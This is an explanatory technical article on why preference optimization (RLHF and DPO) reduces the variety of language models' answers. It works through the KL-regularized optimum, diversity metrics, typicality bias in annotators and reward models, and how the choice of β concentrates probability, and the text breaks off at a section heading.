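# Causes of diversity collapse in preference optimization of language models

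## How preference optimization works and what diversity collapse means

Diversity collapse is a large fall in the variety of a language model's answers to the same prompt after the training that turns the model into an assistant. Many papers call it mode collapse, after a similar fault in an older family of generative models. A user who asks an assistant for a short story or a view on a contested question, then asks again in a new conversation, tends to get a similar answer. The base model, which has learned only to predict text, gives more varied answers. Researchers disagree about which step between the base model and the assistant causes the loss of variety, and part of the disagreement depends on a short piece of mathematics.

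### From base model to assistant

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), given the text so far. Software draws a token from those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats, so the same prompt can lead to different answers. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. A setting called temperature controls how tokens are drawn. At 1, the software uses the model's probabilities unchanged. Higher values make them more even, and at 0 the software always picks the most likely token.

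A base model learns from the writing of very many people, so its answers cover the range of what those people might write, including their errors. Some of that range is undesirable in an assistant. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) argues that a model should know about a misconception that half the population believes, but should not assert it in half of its answers. Post-training, which is all the training after the base stage, is partly meant to narrow the range of answers, so it is hard to say when the narrowing has gone too far.

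Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) at OpenAI described an influential version of the recipe in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. They hired 40 contractors after a screening test. The contractors first wrote example answers, and the team trained the base model GPT-3 to imitate them on about 13,000 prompts, a step called supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Next, the contractors ranked several model answers to each of about 33,000 prompts. The team used these rankings to train a reward model, a second network that gives each answer a single score meant to predict which answer the contractors would prefer. Finally, without any more human labels, the language model answered 31,000 further prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), adjusted the language model to raise the score.

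Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) fits a reward model to human preferences, then trains the language model to score highly on it. The contractors preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that the preferences used in training were mostly those of the contractors and the researchers, not a broader notion of human values.

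### The Bradley-Terry model of choice

People compare two answers more easily than they write a perfect one, which is why the data consist of comparisons. Turning comparisons into scores takes an assumption about how people choose. The usual choice is the Bradley-Terry model, which supposes that every answer y has a hidden worth r(y) and that a person picks y₁ over y₂ with probability

P(y₁ over y₂) = exp(r(y₁)) / [exp(r(y₁)) + exp(r(y₂))].

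If two answers have equal worth, each has a 50% chance of winning the comparison. An answer whose worth is higher by 1 has a 73% chance, and one whose worth is higher by 0.1 has a 52.5% chance. These probabilities depend only on the difference in worth, so adding the same constant to every answer's worth doesn't change them. Engineers train the reward model by adjusting its parameters to make the annotators' choices as probable as possible. For each pair, they minimize −log σ(r(y_w) − r(y_l)), where y_w is the winner, y_l is the loser, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)) is the logistic function.

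The formula gives each answer a single reward, which is the same for every annotator. Suppose 60% of annotators choose answer A over answer B because they hold different values from the other 40%. The fitted reward for A is then about 0.4 higher than for B. The gap would be the same if all the annotators shared the same values and slightly preferred A, but chose somewhat inconsistently. For this reason, Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) object in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* that RLHF treats variation between people as noise.

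### The objective and its exact solution

Training for the highest score alone would have an obvious best solution: put all the probability on the top-scoring answer. It would also push the language model towards strange text on which the reward model's scores mean little. The standard objective therefore subtracts a charge for departing from a reference model, normally the model that came out of supervised fine-tuning. For a given prompt, training looks for the probabilities π that maximize

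(average of r(y) over answers drawn from π) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average of log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) over answers drawn from π. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities and grows as π puts probability on answers that were unlikely under the reference model. The number β sets the weight of the KL penalty, so a small β restrains π only weakly. According to Rafailov and colleagues, the penalty is meant to keep the model near the text on which the reward model is accurate and to preserve variety by preventing a collapse onto single high-reward answers.

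The best π has an exact formula, and the derivation takes only a few lines. Write the objective as one sum over answers:

Σ π(y) · [r(y) − β log(π(y)/π_ref(y))].

Dividing by −β turns the maximum into a minimum, of

Σ π(y) · [log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) − r(y)/β].

Since r(y)/β is the logarithm of exp(r(y)/β), the bracket equals the logarithm of π(y) divided by π_ref(y)·exp(r(y)/β). That divisor is almost a probability distribution, except that it need not add up to 1. Let Z be its total over all answers, and define

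π*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z.

The quantity to minimize becomes KL(π ‖ π*) − log Z. The term log Z does not depend on π, and a KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical. The minimum is therefore at π = π*, where π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y)·exp(r(y)/β).

In words: take each answer's starting probability, multiply it by an exponential of its reward, and rescale so that everything adds up to 1. Several things follow at once. Two answers with equal reward keep the ratio they had in the reference model, whatever β is. An answer that had no probability at the start gets none at the end. Between two answers with different rewards, the odds change by a factor of exp(difference/β). With β at 0.05 and a reward lead of 0.1 the factor is e², about 7.4, so two answers that began level end at roughly 88% and 12%. (The same lead, in the Bradley-Terry model, describes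 annotators who split 52.5 to 47.5.)

The derivation assumes that π can be any distribution, but a real network trained for a finite time only approximates π*. An observed collapse may therefore come from π* itself or from the difference between π* and the trained network.

### DPO, a second route to the same optimum

Direct preference optimization (DPO), the method that Rafailov and colleagues introduced, runs the formula backwards. Solving it for the reward gives

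r(y) = β log(π*(y)/π_ref(y)) + β log Z.

Substitute this into the Bradley-Terry model, where only differences count, and the awkward term β log Z cancels, because it is the same for two answers to one prompt. The probability that an annotator picks the winner now involves nothing except the language model and the reference model. Engineers can train the language model directly on the recorded pairs by minimizing

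−log σ( β log(π(y_w)/π_ref(y_w)) − β log(π(y_l)/π_ref(y_l)) ).

Direct preference optimization (DPO) needs no separate reward model and samples no new answers during training. Each update raises the probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the rejected one, with the largest steps on pairs the model currently ranks incorrectly. Liu, Fang and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* that the KL penalty is still present implicitly, through the reference model.

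If the Bradley-Terry assumption holds, RLHF and DPO aim at the same optimal policy π*, so the shape of π* can explain diversity collapse in both. Explanations based on flaws in a separately trained reward model need a different form for DPO, which defines the reward only through a ratio between two language models.

### What can vary, and where

Answers to a question can differ in wording, meaning, stance and moral reasoning. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, use the example of whether a city should expand its car-free streets. "Close more streets to cars" and "Cars should lose access to more streets" differ only in wording. "Close more streets, but exempt delivery vans" differs from them in meaning, and "Leave the streets alone" takes another stance. Two people may also want the closures for different moral reasons. One may want children to be able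 to play there safely, while the other may think drivers have no claim to so much public space. A model could lose any of these kinds of variety and keep the rest.

Variety can also shrink among answers to one prompt or across answers to different prompts. Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, define per-input diversity as the variety among many answers to the same prompt, averaged over prompts, and across-input diversity as the variety among single answers to many different prompts. High per-input diversity does not guarantee high across-input diversity, as *Measuring and Improving Semantic Diversity of Dialogue Generation* (2022) notes. For example, a model might write sixteen fairly different stories for every prompt but set nearly all of them, whatever the prompt, in the same sort of village.

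In *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, O'Mahony and colleagues distinguish the spread of probability over the next token from the variety of finished outputs. A model can spread probability over many tokens at each step and still produce similar outputs. They found that supervised fine-tuning and reward-based training affect the two differently.

### How researchers measure it

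The simplest measures of diversity count distinct runs of one to five words, with a correction for length, to capture variety in wording. To measure variety in meaning, researchers use a network such as Sentence-BERT to turn each answer into a list of numbers called an embedding. Answers with similar meanings get similar embeddings. The pairwise embedding distance is one minus the average similarity over all pairs of answers.

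An average distance is hard to picture, so many papers also report an effective number of distinct answers. The Vendi Score, which Friedman and Dieng adapted from ecology, starts from a table of the similarities between all n answers. Once the table is divided by n, its eigenvalues add up to 1 and can be treated as probabilities, and the score is the exponential of their entropy. According to *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* (2026), it ranges from 1, when the answers are identical, to n, when they have nothing in common. *The Vendi Score* (2022) describes a set with a score of m as being as diverse as m completely dissimilar items.

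The benchmark *NoveltyBench* (2025) uses a more literal count, scoring a model by the number of functionally different answers it gives. According to *Creative Preference Optimization* (2025), a classifier trained on 1,100 hand-labelled pairs of answers decides whether two answers are functionally the same.

*Semantic Diversity in Dialogue with Natural Language Inference* (Stasaski and Hearst, 2022) introduced contradiction scores. A network trained on natural language inference scores each pair of answers +1 if one contradicts the other, −1 if one implies the other, and 0 otherwise.

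A small example shows how much the measures can differ. Suppose there are four answers to the question about car-free streets and, for simplicity, that any two have a similarity of either 1 or 0.

| Four answers | Mean embedding distance | Effective number (Vendi) | Distinct answers | Mean contradiction score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All yes, for one reason | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Three yes for one reason, one no | 0.5 | 1.75 | 2 | 0 |
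| Two yes for one reason, two no | 0.67 | 2 | 2 | +0.33 |
| Four yes, each for a different reason | 1 | 4 | 4 | 0 |

In the second row, four answers make six pairs. Three pairs match and three clash, so the mean distance is 0.5 and the contradictions cancel the implications. The eigenvalues are 0.75 and 0.25, which gives an entropy of 0.56 and an exponential of 1.75. The count of distinct answers is the same for this set and the evenly split one below it. The last row has the highest value on three of the four measures, although every answer in it takes the same side. That set would seem collapsed to someone who cares about stance but rich to someone who cares about moral reasons. Real similarities fall between 0 and 1, and two answers on one subject can have a small embedding distance while disagreeing, so it is worth reporting a contradiction score as well.

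NoveltyBench drew ten answers per prompt and found an average of 1.94 distinct ones from Claude 3.5 Haiku and 2.04 from Claude 3 Opus, two Anthropic models from 2024. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, drew sixteen answers per prompt from versions of the open model Olmo 3. The effective number of distinct answers was about 3.4 for the base model and about 1.8 at the end of post-training, though researchers dispute how much of such a fall is a real loss. On creative writing prompts, their measure of variety in wording rose from 0.23 to 0.80 in one line of models, while embedding distance fell from 0.54 to 0.20. The stories had become more similar in content even though their wording varied more, so the wording measure alone would have shown a gain in diversity.

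### Three ways to respect disagreement

Variety alone is a poor target for questions on which people disagree, because a model could express many different opinions that nobody holds. Sorensen and colleagues define three better targets.

A model shows Overton pluralism if it presents all the reasonable answers to a question. The name comes from the Overton window, political scientists' term for the range of acceptable opinion. An answer is reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if large parts of the population would agree with it. A model can present these answers in a single long reply, for example by making the case for expanding car-free streets broadly, for expanding them with exemptions, and for leaving them as they are. Someone has to decide which answers are reasonable, and a careless decision produces false balance.

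Steerable pluralism concerns how a model responds when the prompt asks for a perspective. Steerability is the model's ability to express that perspective faithfully. For example, if a user tells the model to put access for people with limited mobility first, the model should reason faithfully from that priority. A changed reply is not enough to show steerability, because a model can respond to the name of a social group with a stereotype of it, as Wu and Bodhwani warn.

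Under distributional pluralism, a model gives each answer about as often as some named population does. If half the residents want broad expansion, 30% want exemptions and 20% want no change, the model's answers over repeated runs should match those proportions. The model then also expresses harmful opinions as often as the population does, and it is unclear which population a general-purpose assistant should match. A model can also match the overall proportions while misrepresenting groups within the population. Wu and Bodhwani imagine two groups of equal size, one choosing option A 80% of the time and the other 20%. A model that swaps the two groups' answers still matches the overall 50–50 split but is off by 60 percentage points for each group.

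Under these definitions, a fall in measured variety does not by itself show that a model has become less pluralistic. A model that gives the same fair survey of positions on every run fully satisfies Overton pluralism. A model can also take the same stance whenever the prompt doesn't ask for one, and still argue any other side well on request. Only distributional pluralism requires answers to differ between runs, and even then they should differ little where the population largely agrees.

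### The first reports, 2022 and 2023

The early reports concern models that are now several generations old and are included here as history. In 2022 the pseudonymous researcher Janus, then at the AI safety company Conjecture, published *Mysteries of mode collapse*, which described the behavior of OpenAI's text-davinci-002. When asked "are bugs real?" at temperature 1, the model repeatedly gave nearly the same reply, that there is no one answer, and assigned many of the tokens probabilities above 99%. When asked for a random integer between 0 and 100, the older base model davinci spread its probability fairly evenly, with slightly more on 42, while text-davinci-002 put much more on 97. Its results were also skewed when the prompt described rolling a fair die.

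Janus raised the sampling temperature to test some readers' suggestion that training had merely lowered the effective temperature. At 1.4 little changed, and at 1.9 the text became nonsense before the stock answer began to vary. When Janus rewrote part of a reply by hand, the continuation usually returned to the same ending. Janus called this pattern an attractor.

The post's original title attributed mode collapse to RLHF. Janus changed it after learning that OpenAI had not trained text-davinci-002 with RLHF, and explained the error in *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse*. A commenter there relayed OpenAI's statement that it had trained the model by supervised fine-tuning on human demonstrations and on model samples that labelers had rated 7 out of 7. RLHF may still have contributed indirectly, because the samples came from a mix of earlier trained models. If RLHF had shaped some of those,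 fine-tuning may have copied their narrow range of outputs. Janus also recounted an anecdote from Paul Christiano, formerly of OpenAI, about a model that was overoptimized for a positive-sentiment reward and steered every story to a wedding party.

Scale AI's *How Much Better is OpenAI’s Newest GPT-3 Model?* confirms that the successor model, text-davinci-003, was trained with RLHF. A reply to Janus from Conjecture in March 2023, *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, found that this model lacked the fixation on 97. Across four random-number prompts, the base model did not have consistently higher entropy than the trained ones. The reply argued that the KL penalty should protect RLHF models from mode collapse, whereas ordinary fine-tuning usually has no such penalty. Its evidence was limited to a handful of prompts with mostly one-token answers, and a commenter objected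 that text-davinci-003 wrote far more uniform poetry than text-davinci-002. The commenter also noted that in the wedding-party case, each next word might look as unpredictable as before even though all the stories ended the same way.

Kirk and colleagues went beyond anecdotes by running a controlled comparison. They trained the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA base model to summarize Reddit posts by supervised fine-tuning, then trained it further by RLHF with β at 0.05. They drew 16 summaries for each of 500 posts. After RLHF, summaries of the same post were much less diverse in wording and embedding distance, but the contradiction score showed no meaningful difference. Diversity across posts fell only slightly. Using the RLHF reward model to pick the best of 16 samples from the fine-tuned model did not reduce diversity across posts in wording or embedding distance, so the reward model alone cannot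 explain the drop across posts.

This result has two limits. In initial tests on their other task, following general instructions, Kirk and colleagues found no meaningful difference in diversity, which they attributed to long answers that their measures handle badly. The comparison also starts with the fine-tuned model, so it leaves out any diversity already lost in supervised fine-tuning. Later work on open models covers the whole sequence of stages. *I've Seen How This Goes* (2026) found that diversity fell at every stage for OLMo-2-7B, and Karouzos and colleagues found that the stage with the largest fall varies with the training data.

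Kirk and colleagues also tried to preserve diversity by increasing the KL penalty, the term in the objective that keeps the model close to its more varied starting point. Performance dropped, as they expected, but per-input diversity dropped too. They left the question of why RLHF reduces per-input diversity to future work.

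## The case that annotators prefer typical answers

Annotators' preferences may cause the loss of diversity, which would answer the question Kirk and colleagues left open. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that people comparing two answers tend to favor the more familiar one even when it is no better, a tendency they call typicality bias. If they are right, then even with a reward model that predicts annotators perfectly and an optimizer that reaches the exact optimum π*, the trained model would give narrower answers than the model it started from. The same would hold for DPO. More data would not help, because a larger sample measures the same biased preferences more precisely. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) likewise notes that a perfectly estimated reward can preserve the bias.

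The effect should be largest where many answers are about equally good, as with a request for a joke, because annotators' preference for the familiar then has more influence on which answer they choose. It should matter little for a question with one right answer. In one test by Zhang and colleagues, a model given the same request for a joke about cars five times made the same pun each time, about a flat tire and a fork in the road.

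### Why people might favor familiar text

The hypothesis draws on older findings in psychology. In 1968, Robert Zajonc described the mere-exposure effect, in which people come to like things more after encountering them repeatedly. Research on processing fluency found that people judge material to be truer and better when it is easy to process. Zhang and colleagues also cite the availability heuristic, which makes things that come easily to mind seem more likely, and schema congruity theory, which predicts that people examine information less critically when it fits what they already believe.

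These findings are about human judgment in general, and none concerns paid annotators comparing chatbot answers. They plausibly extend to preference data, since someone reading two long answers may well mistake ease of reading for quality. But this needs its own evidence, and people also enjoy surprise, especially in jokes and stories, which could lead annotators to prefer less typical answers.

### From a small bias to a sharpened distribution

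To put the hypothesis into the standard mathematics, Zhang and colleagues need a number for how typical an answer is. They use the logarithm of the probability that a base model gives it, on the assumption that text the model finds likely is text of a familiar kind. They then split the reward for an answer y into three parts:

r(y) = r_true(y) + α log π_ref(y) + ε.

Here r_true is the real usefulness of the answer, α is the strength of the typicality bias, and ε is noise that depends only on the prompt. If α is above zero, the more typical of two equally useful answers gets the higher reward.

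The optimum of the RLHF objective is π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y)·exp(r(y)/β). Substituting the three-part reward gives

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp(r_true(y)/β) · exp((α/β) log π_ref(y)) · exp(ε/β).

The last factor is the same for every answer to the prompt, so it disappears when the probabilities are rescaled to add up to 1. The factor before it equals π_ref(y) raised to the power α/β. Combining it with the π_ref(y) at the front leaves

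π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^γ · exp(r_true(y)/β), where γ = 1 + α/β.

Among answers with equal true usefulness, the optimum is therefore the reference distribution raised to the power γ. Any positive α makes γ greater than 1, which shifts probability from unlikely answers to likely ones. As γ grows, nearly all the probability moves to the most typical answer in the group. The same happens when the answers differ in true usefulness, as long as the differences are small enough.

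Suppose a prompt has two equally good answers, to which the reference model gives 60% and 40%. Suppose also that α is 0.57, a value that Zhang and colleagues estimated from human ratings, and β is 0.1. Then γ is 6.7, and the odds of 1.5 to 1 become 1.5^6.7 to 1, or about 15 to 1, which is a split of about 94% to 6%. With β at 0.05, the value that Kirk and colleagues used, γ is 12.4 and the rarer answer falls to under 1%. With β at 1, the split would move only to about 65% to 35%.

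The annotators' bias in this example is mild. The typical answer's reward is higher by 0.57 × log 1.5, or 0.23, so under the Bradley-Terry model annotators would choose it about 56% of the time. Optimization with a weak KL penalty makes the model give the typical answer almost every time. To keep its original 40% probability, the unusual answer would need a 0.23 advantage in actual quality.

The formula simplifies by using π_ref for both the base model that measures typicality and the model from which training starts. In practice, training normally starts from a supervised fine-tuned model. The two factors then no longer combine into a single power, and the optimum among equally good answers is proportional to π_SFT(y) · π_base(y)^(α/β). This still favors answers that are likely under the base model, but how narrow the distribution is also depends on the supervised fine-tuning.

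### The test on human ratings

The derivation shows what follows if α is positive. To test whether it is, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a dataset in which raters scored each answer separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They formed 6,874 pairs in which both answers responded to the same prompt and had equal correctness scores, then computed each answer's average log-probability per token under two large base models, Llama 3.1 405B and GLM 4.5. They fitted a Bradley-Terry regression to see whether the more probable answer tended to receive the higher helpfulness score.

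Annotators tended to prefer the more typical answer. The estimate of α was 0.57 with Llama and 0.65 with GLM, each with a standard error of about 0.07, so chance is a very unlikely explanation. When one answer was more typical than the other by one standard deviation of the differences in the data, its odds of winning rose by a factor of 1.42 to 1.47. Moving from one standard deviation below the average difference to one above it raised the probability of winning by 17 to 19 percentage points. A second regression, which used all 28,283 pairs and adjusted for differences in correctness, gave estimates of 0.46 and 0.49.

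Most preference datasets have no separate score for correctness, so Zhang and colleagues used a cruder check on further data. They sampled 2,500 pairs from each of four datasets and counted how often a base model assigned the preferred answer a higher probability than the rejected one. Across five base models, the rate was 4 to 12 percentage points above the 50% expected by chance.

The agreement between base models and annotators is weaker evidence of typicality bias than the HelpSteer regression. If good answers are generally more probable than bad ones, a base model will agree with annotators more than half the time even if the annotators have no such bias. Agreement was generally higher with larger base models, but we would expect that with or without this bias, because a larger model should be better at predicting both good text and familiar text. And one of the four datasets, UltraFeedback,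 contains judgments by GPT-4, which are not evidence about human psychology.

### Problems with the inference

Even the HelpSteer result doesn't isolate a preference for typical answers, because two equally correct answers may differ in clarity, organization or relevance to the question. A clumsy or rambling answer is both less helpful and less probable under a base model, so some of the measured α may reflect a preference for good writing. The regression uses pairs matched on correctness but doesn't control for anything else, including length.

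Typicality is hard to separate from quality in practice. Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026) found this in *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, a study of short stories by two open families of 7-billion-parameter models, OLMo-2 and Zephyr. When they tried to make Zephyr's stories less predictable for a cleaner comparison, their methods also broke some of the stories, often enough that no clean contrast met the quality threshold they had set in advance. They also cite earlier work in which text quality fell at both ends of the likelihood range, a pattern that a linear term such as α log π_ref cannot represent. Part of a positive α may reflect annotators rejecting incoherent text at the low-likelihood end.

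The worked example also has a mismatch of units. In the derivation, α multiplies the log-probability of the whole answer, summed over its tokens, but in the regression it multiplies the average per token. For an answer of 200 tokens, a coefficient of 0.57 on the average equals a coefficient of about 0.003 on the sum. With β at 0.1, γ is then about 1.03 instead of 6.7, and a 60/40 split barely changes. For a joke of 20 tokens, γ would be about 1.3. The figure of 94 to 6 therefore illustrates the mechanism but does not predict the split for real answers, except perhaps those that are one token long.

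A bias on the per-token average can still reduce diversity, but in a different way. Suppose half of a model's stories are conventional in style and half are odd, that all are equally good, and that the conventional ones are more typical by one standard deviation in the HelpSteer sense. The odds factor of 1.42 corresponds to a reward gap of 0.35. Dividing by a β of 0.1 gives 3.5, so the optimum multiplies the odds in favor of conventional stories by e^3.5, or about 33, which makes them 97% of the output. Equally typical stories within the conventional half keep their relative proportions. On these numbers, typicality bias could remove a whole style of writing, but it would not easily explain why a model tells one particular joke five times in a row.

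The largest question is how much of the collapse typicality bias accounts for, and a positive α does not answer it. The abstract of the ICML 2026 version of *Verbalized Sampling* says that the bias "plays a central role in mode collapse". The paper's discussion of earlier work makes a weaker claim, that a data bias "exacerbates the algorithmic causes". The weaker claim fits the evidence better. The regression measures a tendency in the ratings, and the main experiments test verbalized sampling, a prompting method meant to restore variety. Neither compares models trained with and without the bias.

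One result fits poorly with a central role for typicality bias. The formula implies that a larger β brings γ closer to 1 and so preserves more variety, yet when Kirk and colleagues increased the KL penalty, diversity for each prompt fell. This finding is a problem for any explanation based on the exact optimum, not only for typicality bias, and it suggests that something besides the shape of π* affected diversity in their experiment.

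The other result comes from Nik Khah and Bahreini, who measured how surprising each family's stories were to a base model from the other family. If preference optimization sharpens a model towards typical text, its stories should become less surprising at that stage. Instead, the drop came earlier, in supervised fine-tuning. Zephyr's stories were 24.9% less surprising per token after fine-tuning than at the base stage, and 24.0% less after DPO. The figures for OLMo-2 were 9.2% and 7.0%. The study used only ten story prompts and two small model families, so it cannot rule out an effect elsewhere, but preference optimization did not make these stories more typical by this measure.

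### Annotators or reward models?

The bias could also come from the reward model. Engineers usually build it from an existing language model, which may add its own bias toward probable text.

In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) looked for this preference in ten open reward models. They asked for the best, greatest or worst thing ever, in one word, and scored every token in each model's vocabulary as a reply. More frequent English words scored higher in all ten models for "best", in eight for "greatest" and in seven for "worst". Positive words are also common, which could explain part of the pattern. After the researchers controlled for sentiment, the link was significant in two models for "best", five for "greatest" and eight for "worst".

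Reward models' bias towards frequent words is present in some settings and inconsistent in others, and the test covers only one-word replies. Christian and colleagues compare the bias to the mere-exposure effect in people, but they suspect that it comes from the base model. Word frequency alone cannot settle whether the source is the base model or the annotators, because annotators who like common words would also produce a reward model that scores those words highly.

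A better test keeps the preference data fixed and changes the base model. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, trained reward models from Llama and Gemma base models on the same data with the same settings. The Llama versions gave relatively higher scores to words about individual achievement and freedom, and the Gemma versions to words about love and relationships. The probabilities that the Llama and Gemma models gave to those words before reward training showed the same difference. The annotators cannot have caused this difference, since both sets of reward models learned from the same choices.

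Reward models also inherit preferences about whole answers from their base models. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) collected answers to 977 prompts from eight language models and had reward models with different base models rank them. Reward models ranked answers from their own base model, or from closely related models, slightly higher than other reward models did. Because every reward model ranked the same texts, differences in quality cannot explain this. The difference was statistically significant and persisted when the researchers separated the reward models by training data. Training data also affected the rankings, with reward models ranking Tulu's answers higher if the preferences they were trained on included answers from the Tulu family.

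In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested whether reward models are sensitive to the styles of particular language models. For 4,800 answers, they computed how probable each answer was under one language model compared with a panel of others, then correlated this relative probability with the scores of five reward models. The correlations averaged about 0.1 in absolute value and reached 0.2 to 0.4 for particular pairs of models. Some were negative, meaning that the reward model gave lower scores to answers more typical of a certain language model. Because the comparison with the panel largely removes typicality that all the models share, the result concerns the styles of individual models more than familiar text in general. Fein and colleagues could reduce biases about length and answer position by removing a single direction from a reward model's internal activations,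 but they consider style sensitivity too entangled with content for such a simple fix.

These findings complicate the original argument without refuting it. A reward model that inherits part of its base model's log-probabilities adds a term of the same form as α log π_ref, so the optimum sharpens just as it would if the annotators had the bias. The two sources can add up, but a better reward model would remove only the inherited part. DPO has no separate reward model, so only the annotators' part applies to it. The HelpSteer estimate reflects the annotators' preferences, because Zhang and colleagues fitted it directly to human ratings, although some of it may be a reward for quality.

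Malik and colleagues trained Tulu 3 8B by reinforcement learning with 17 different reward models. Reward models of the same lineage with decent benchmark scores raised its average score on nine tasks from 54.1 to about 60. A reward model built on Llama 3.1 Instruct, with a better benchmark score than any of those, left it at 54.5. The researchers advise choosing a reward model from the same lineage as the model being trained. But on their evidence, such a reward model also tends to favor that lineage's habitual text, so the pairing that gives the best task scores may also reinforce existing habits the most. Nobody has yet measured how much this reduces variety.

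### When the judges are AI models

Much open preference data contains few or no human choices. GPT-4 judged the responses in UltraFeedback, and GPT-4o judged a mixture of about 270,000 pairs that Malik and colleagues used for training. Mere exposure and processing fluency are psychological effects in people, so they cannot explain a bias in AI judgments. An AI judge might favor probable text for a more direct reason, which is that it was trained largely to predict text.

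In *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024) compared AI judges with people on 33,000 Chatbot Arena conversations in which users chose between two models' answers. They sorted the pairs by the difference in perplexity, a measure of how surprising a text is to a given model, and checked how often each judge picked the less surprising answer. Four of six open models favored the less surprising answer more strongly than the human users did, and so did the Llama 2 and Llama 3 models in a follow-up. Whether the answer was their own made little difference for most judges. These judges are now several generations old, and the perplexity analysis excluded GPT-4, which favored its own answers most, because its probabilities were not available.

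Familiarity probably explains only part of AI judges' preference for their own answers. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) measured self-preference among the quarter of answers that were least surprising to each judge, where it should have disappeared if familiarity were the full explanation. The self-preference ratio, which is 1 when there is no such bias, was still 1.48 on a coding benchmark but only 1.03 on a medical one.

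If AI judges do favor typical text, a feedback loop seems possible. Post-training makes a model's writing more predictable, the model then favors predictable writing when used as a judge, and the next model, trained on those judgments, becomes narrower still. Nik Khah and Bahreini tested the judging step by using each training stage of OLMo-2 and Zephyr to judge pairs of stories from the other model family. Holding length fixed, they estimated how much more likely a judge was to choose a story as the story became more predictable.

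Training barely changed this preference. OLMo-2's base model already favoured predictable stories slightly, by about 2.5 percentage points on an average pair, and training added less than one point. Zephyr's judges showed no such preference at the base stage, and after DPO the estimate favoured less predictable stories. There is too little data to rule out an increase of up to 2.7 points on an average pair, which would be enough to double OLMo-2's original preference.

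This is evidence against a loop in which the judge's bias gets steadily worse, at least in small models. The effect of a constant bias could still accumulate. If engineers repeat preference optimization k times, use each trained model as the next reference model, and keep the same judge, with bias α, then the exponent for equally good answers is 1 + kα/β. Three rounds therefore add three times as much sharpening as one.

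Nik Khah and Bahreini found a problem with using AI judges to reward originality. They tested whether each judge could distinguish a story from the same words in random order. All the judges passed when asked which text was better. When asked which was more creative, both base models passed but every trained judge failed, and Zephyr's fine-tuned model chose the scrambled words 87% of the time.

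## The case that the training objective concentrates probability

Typicality bias can narrow a model's answers only because preference optimization magnifies small differences in reward. Some researchers think this magnification explains much of the collapse by itself, whichever answers annotators prefer. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) argue in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that the model that best satisfies the standard objective often gives answers with little variety. If so, even a team with unlimited computing power, good data and a perfect optimizer would often end up with a narrow model.

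### The odds between two answers

The argument starts from the optimum, π*(y) = π_ref(y)·exp(r(y)/β)/Z. Nobody can compute Z for a real model, because it is a sum over every possible answer. But Z is the same for all answers to a prompt, so it cancels when we divide the formula for one answer by the formula for another:

π*(y₁)/π*(y₂) = [π_ref(y₁)/π_ref(y₂)] · exp((r(y₁) − r(y₂))/β).

Suppose first that the reference model gives two answers the same probability. The ratio of their probabilities after training then grows exponentially with the gap in their rewards. GX-Chen and colleagues consider a reward gap of 0.1 and a β of 0.001, which they describe as commonly used. The better answer becomes e^100, or about 2.7 × 10^43, times as likely as the other. With a β of 0.1, it becomes only 2.7 times as likely, a split of about 73 to 27. Whether a small reward gap moderately favors one answer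 or nearly eliminates the other therefore depends heavily on β.

Now suppose that the two answers have equal rewards, which leaves their starting odds unchanged at any β. This case is common in mathematics, where engineers usually give every correct answer a reward of 1 and every wrong one 0. If the reference model writes one correct solution 15 times as often as another, so does the optimal policy. Lowering β moves probability from wrong answers to correct ones, but it neither reduces nor increases the imbalance among the correct ones, including any imbalance that came from supervised fine-tuning.

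When both the rewards and the starting probabilities differ, β decides which answer wins. In one simulation by GX-Chen and colleagues, the first answer had a reward of 0.75 and a log-probability of about −4.05 under the reference model. The second was better, with a reward of 1, but rarer, at about −5.95. They tie when β equals the reward gap divided by the gap in log-probability, 0.25/1.90, or about 0.13. The simulated preference did switch from the common answer to the better one as β fell from 0.15 to 0.10. By the formula, the better answer's share of the probability that the two divide between them is 20% at a β of 0.5, 65% at 0.1 and 96% at 0.05. Both answers keep a good share only within a fairly narrow range of β, and other pairs of answers have their tie at other values, so no single setting can balance them all. (The remedy that GX-Chen and colleagues propose adjusts the rewards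 until all good answers tie.)

They also tested the argument on a language model, Qwen2.5-3B. They asked it for a random integer, either 1 or 2, and gave a reward of 1 for either number in the right format. They repeated the training with several values of β and random seeds. In all but one run, the model ended up giving a single number, usually 1, which it had favored at the start.

GX-Chen and colleagues present this result as support for their theory, but it fits only part of the theory. The two numbers earned equal rewards, so the objective's optimum keeps the starting odds between them. A run that starts by producing both numbers and ends by producing only one is more concentrated than the optimum, so the training process itself must have removed the other number.

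### Why reversing the KL penalty does not solve it

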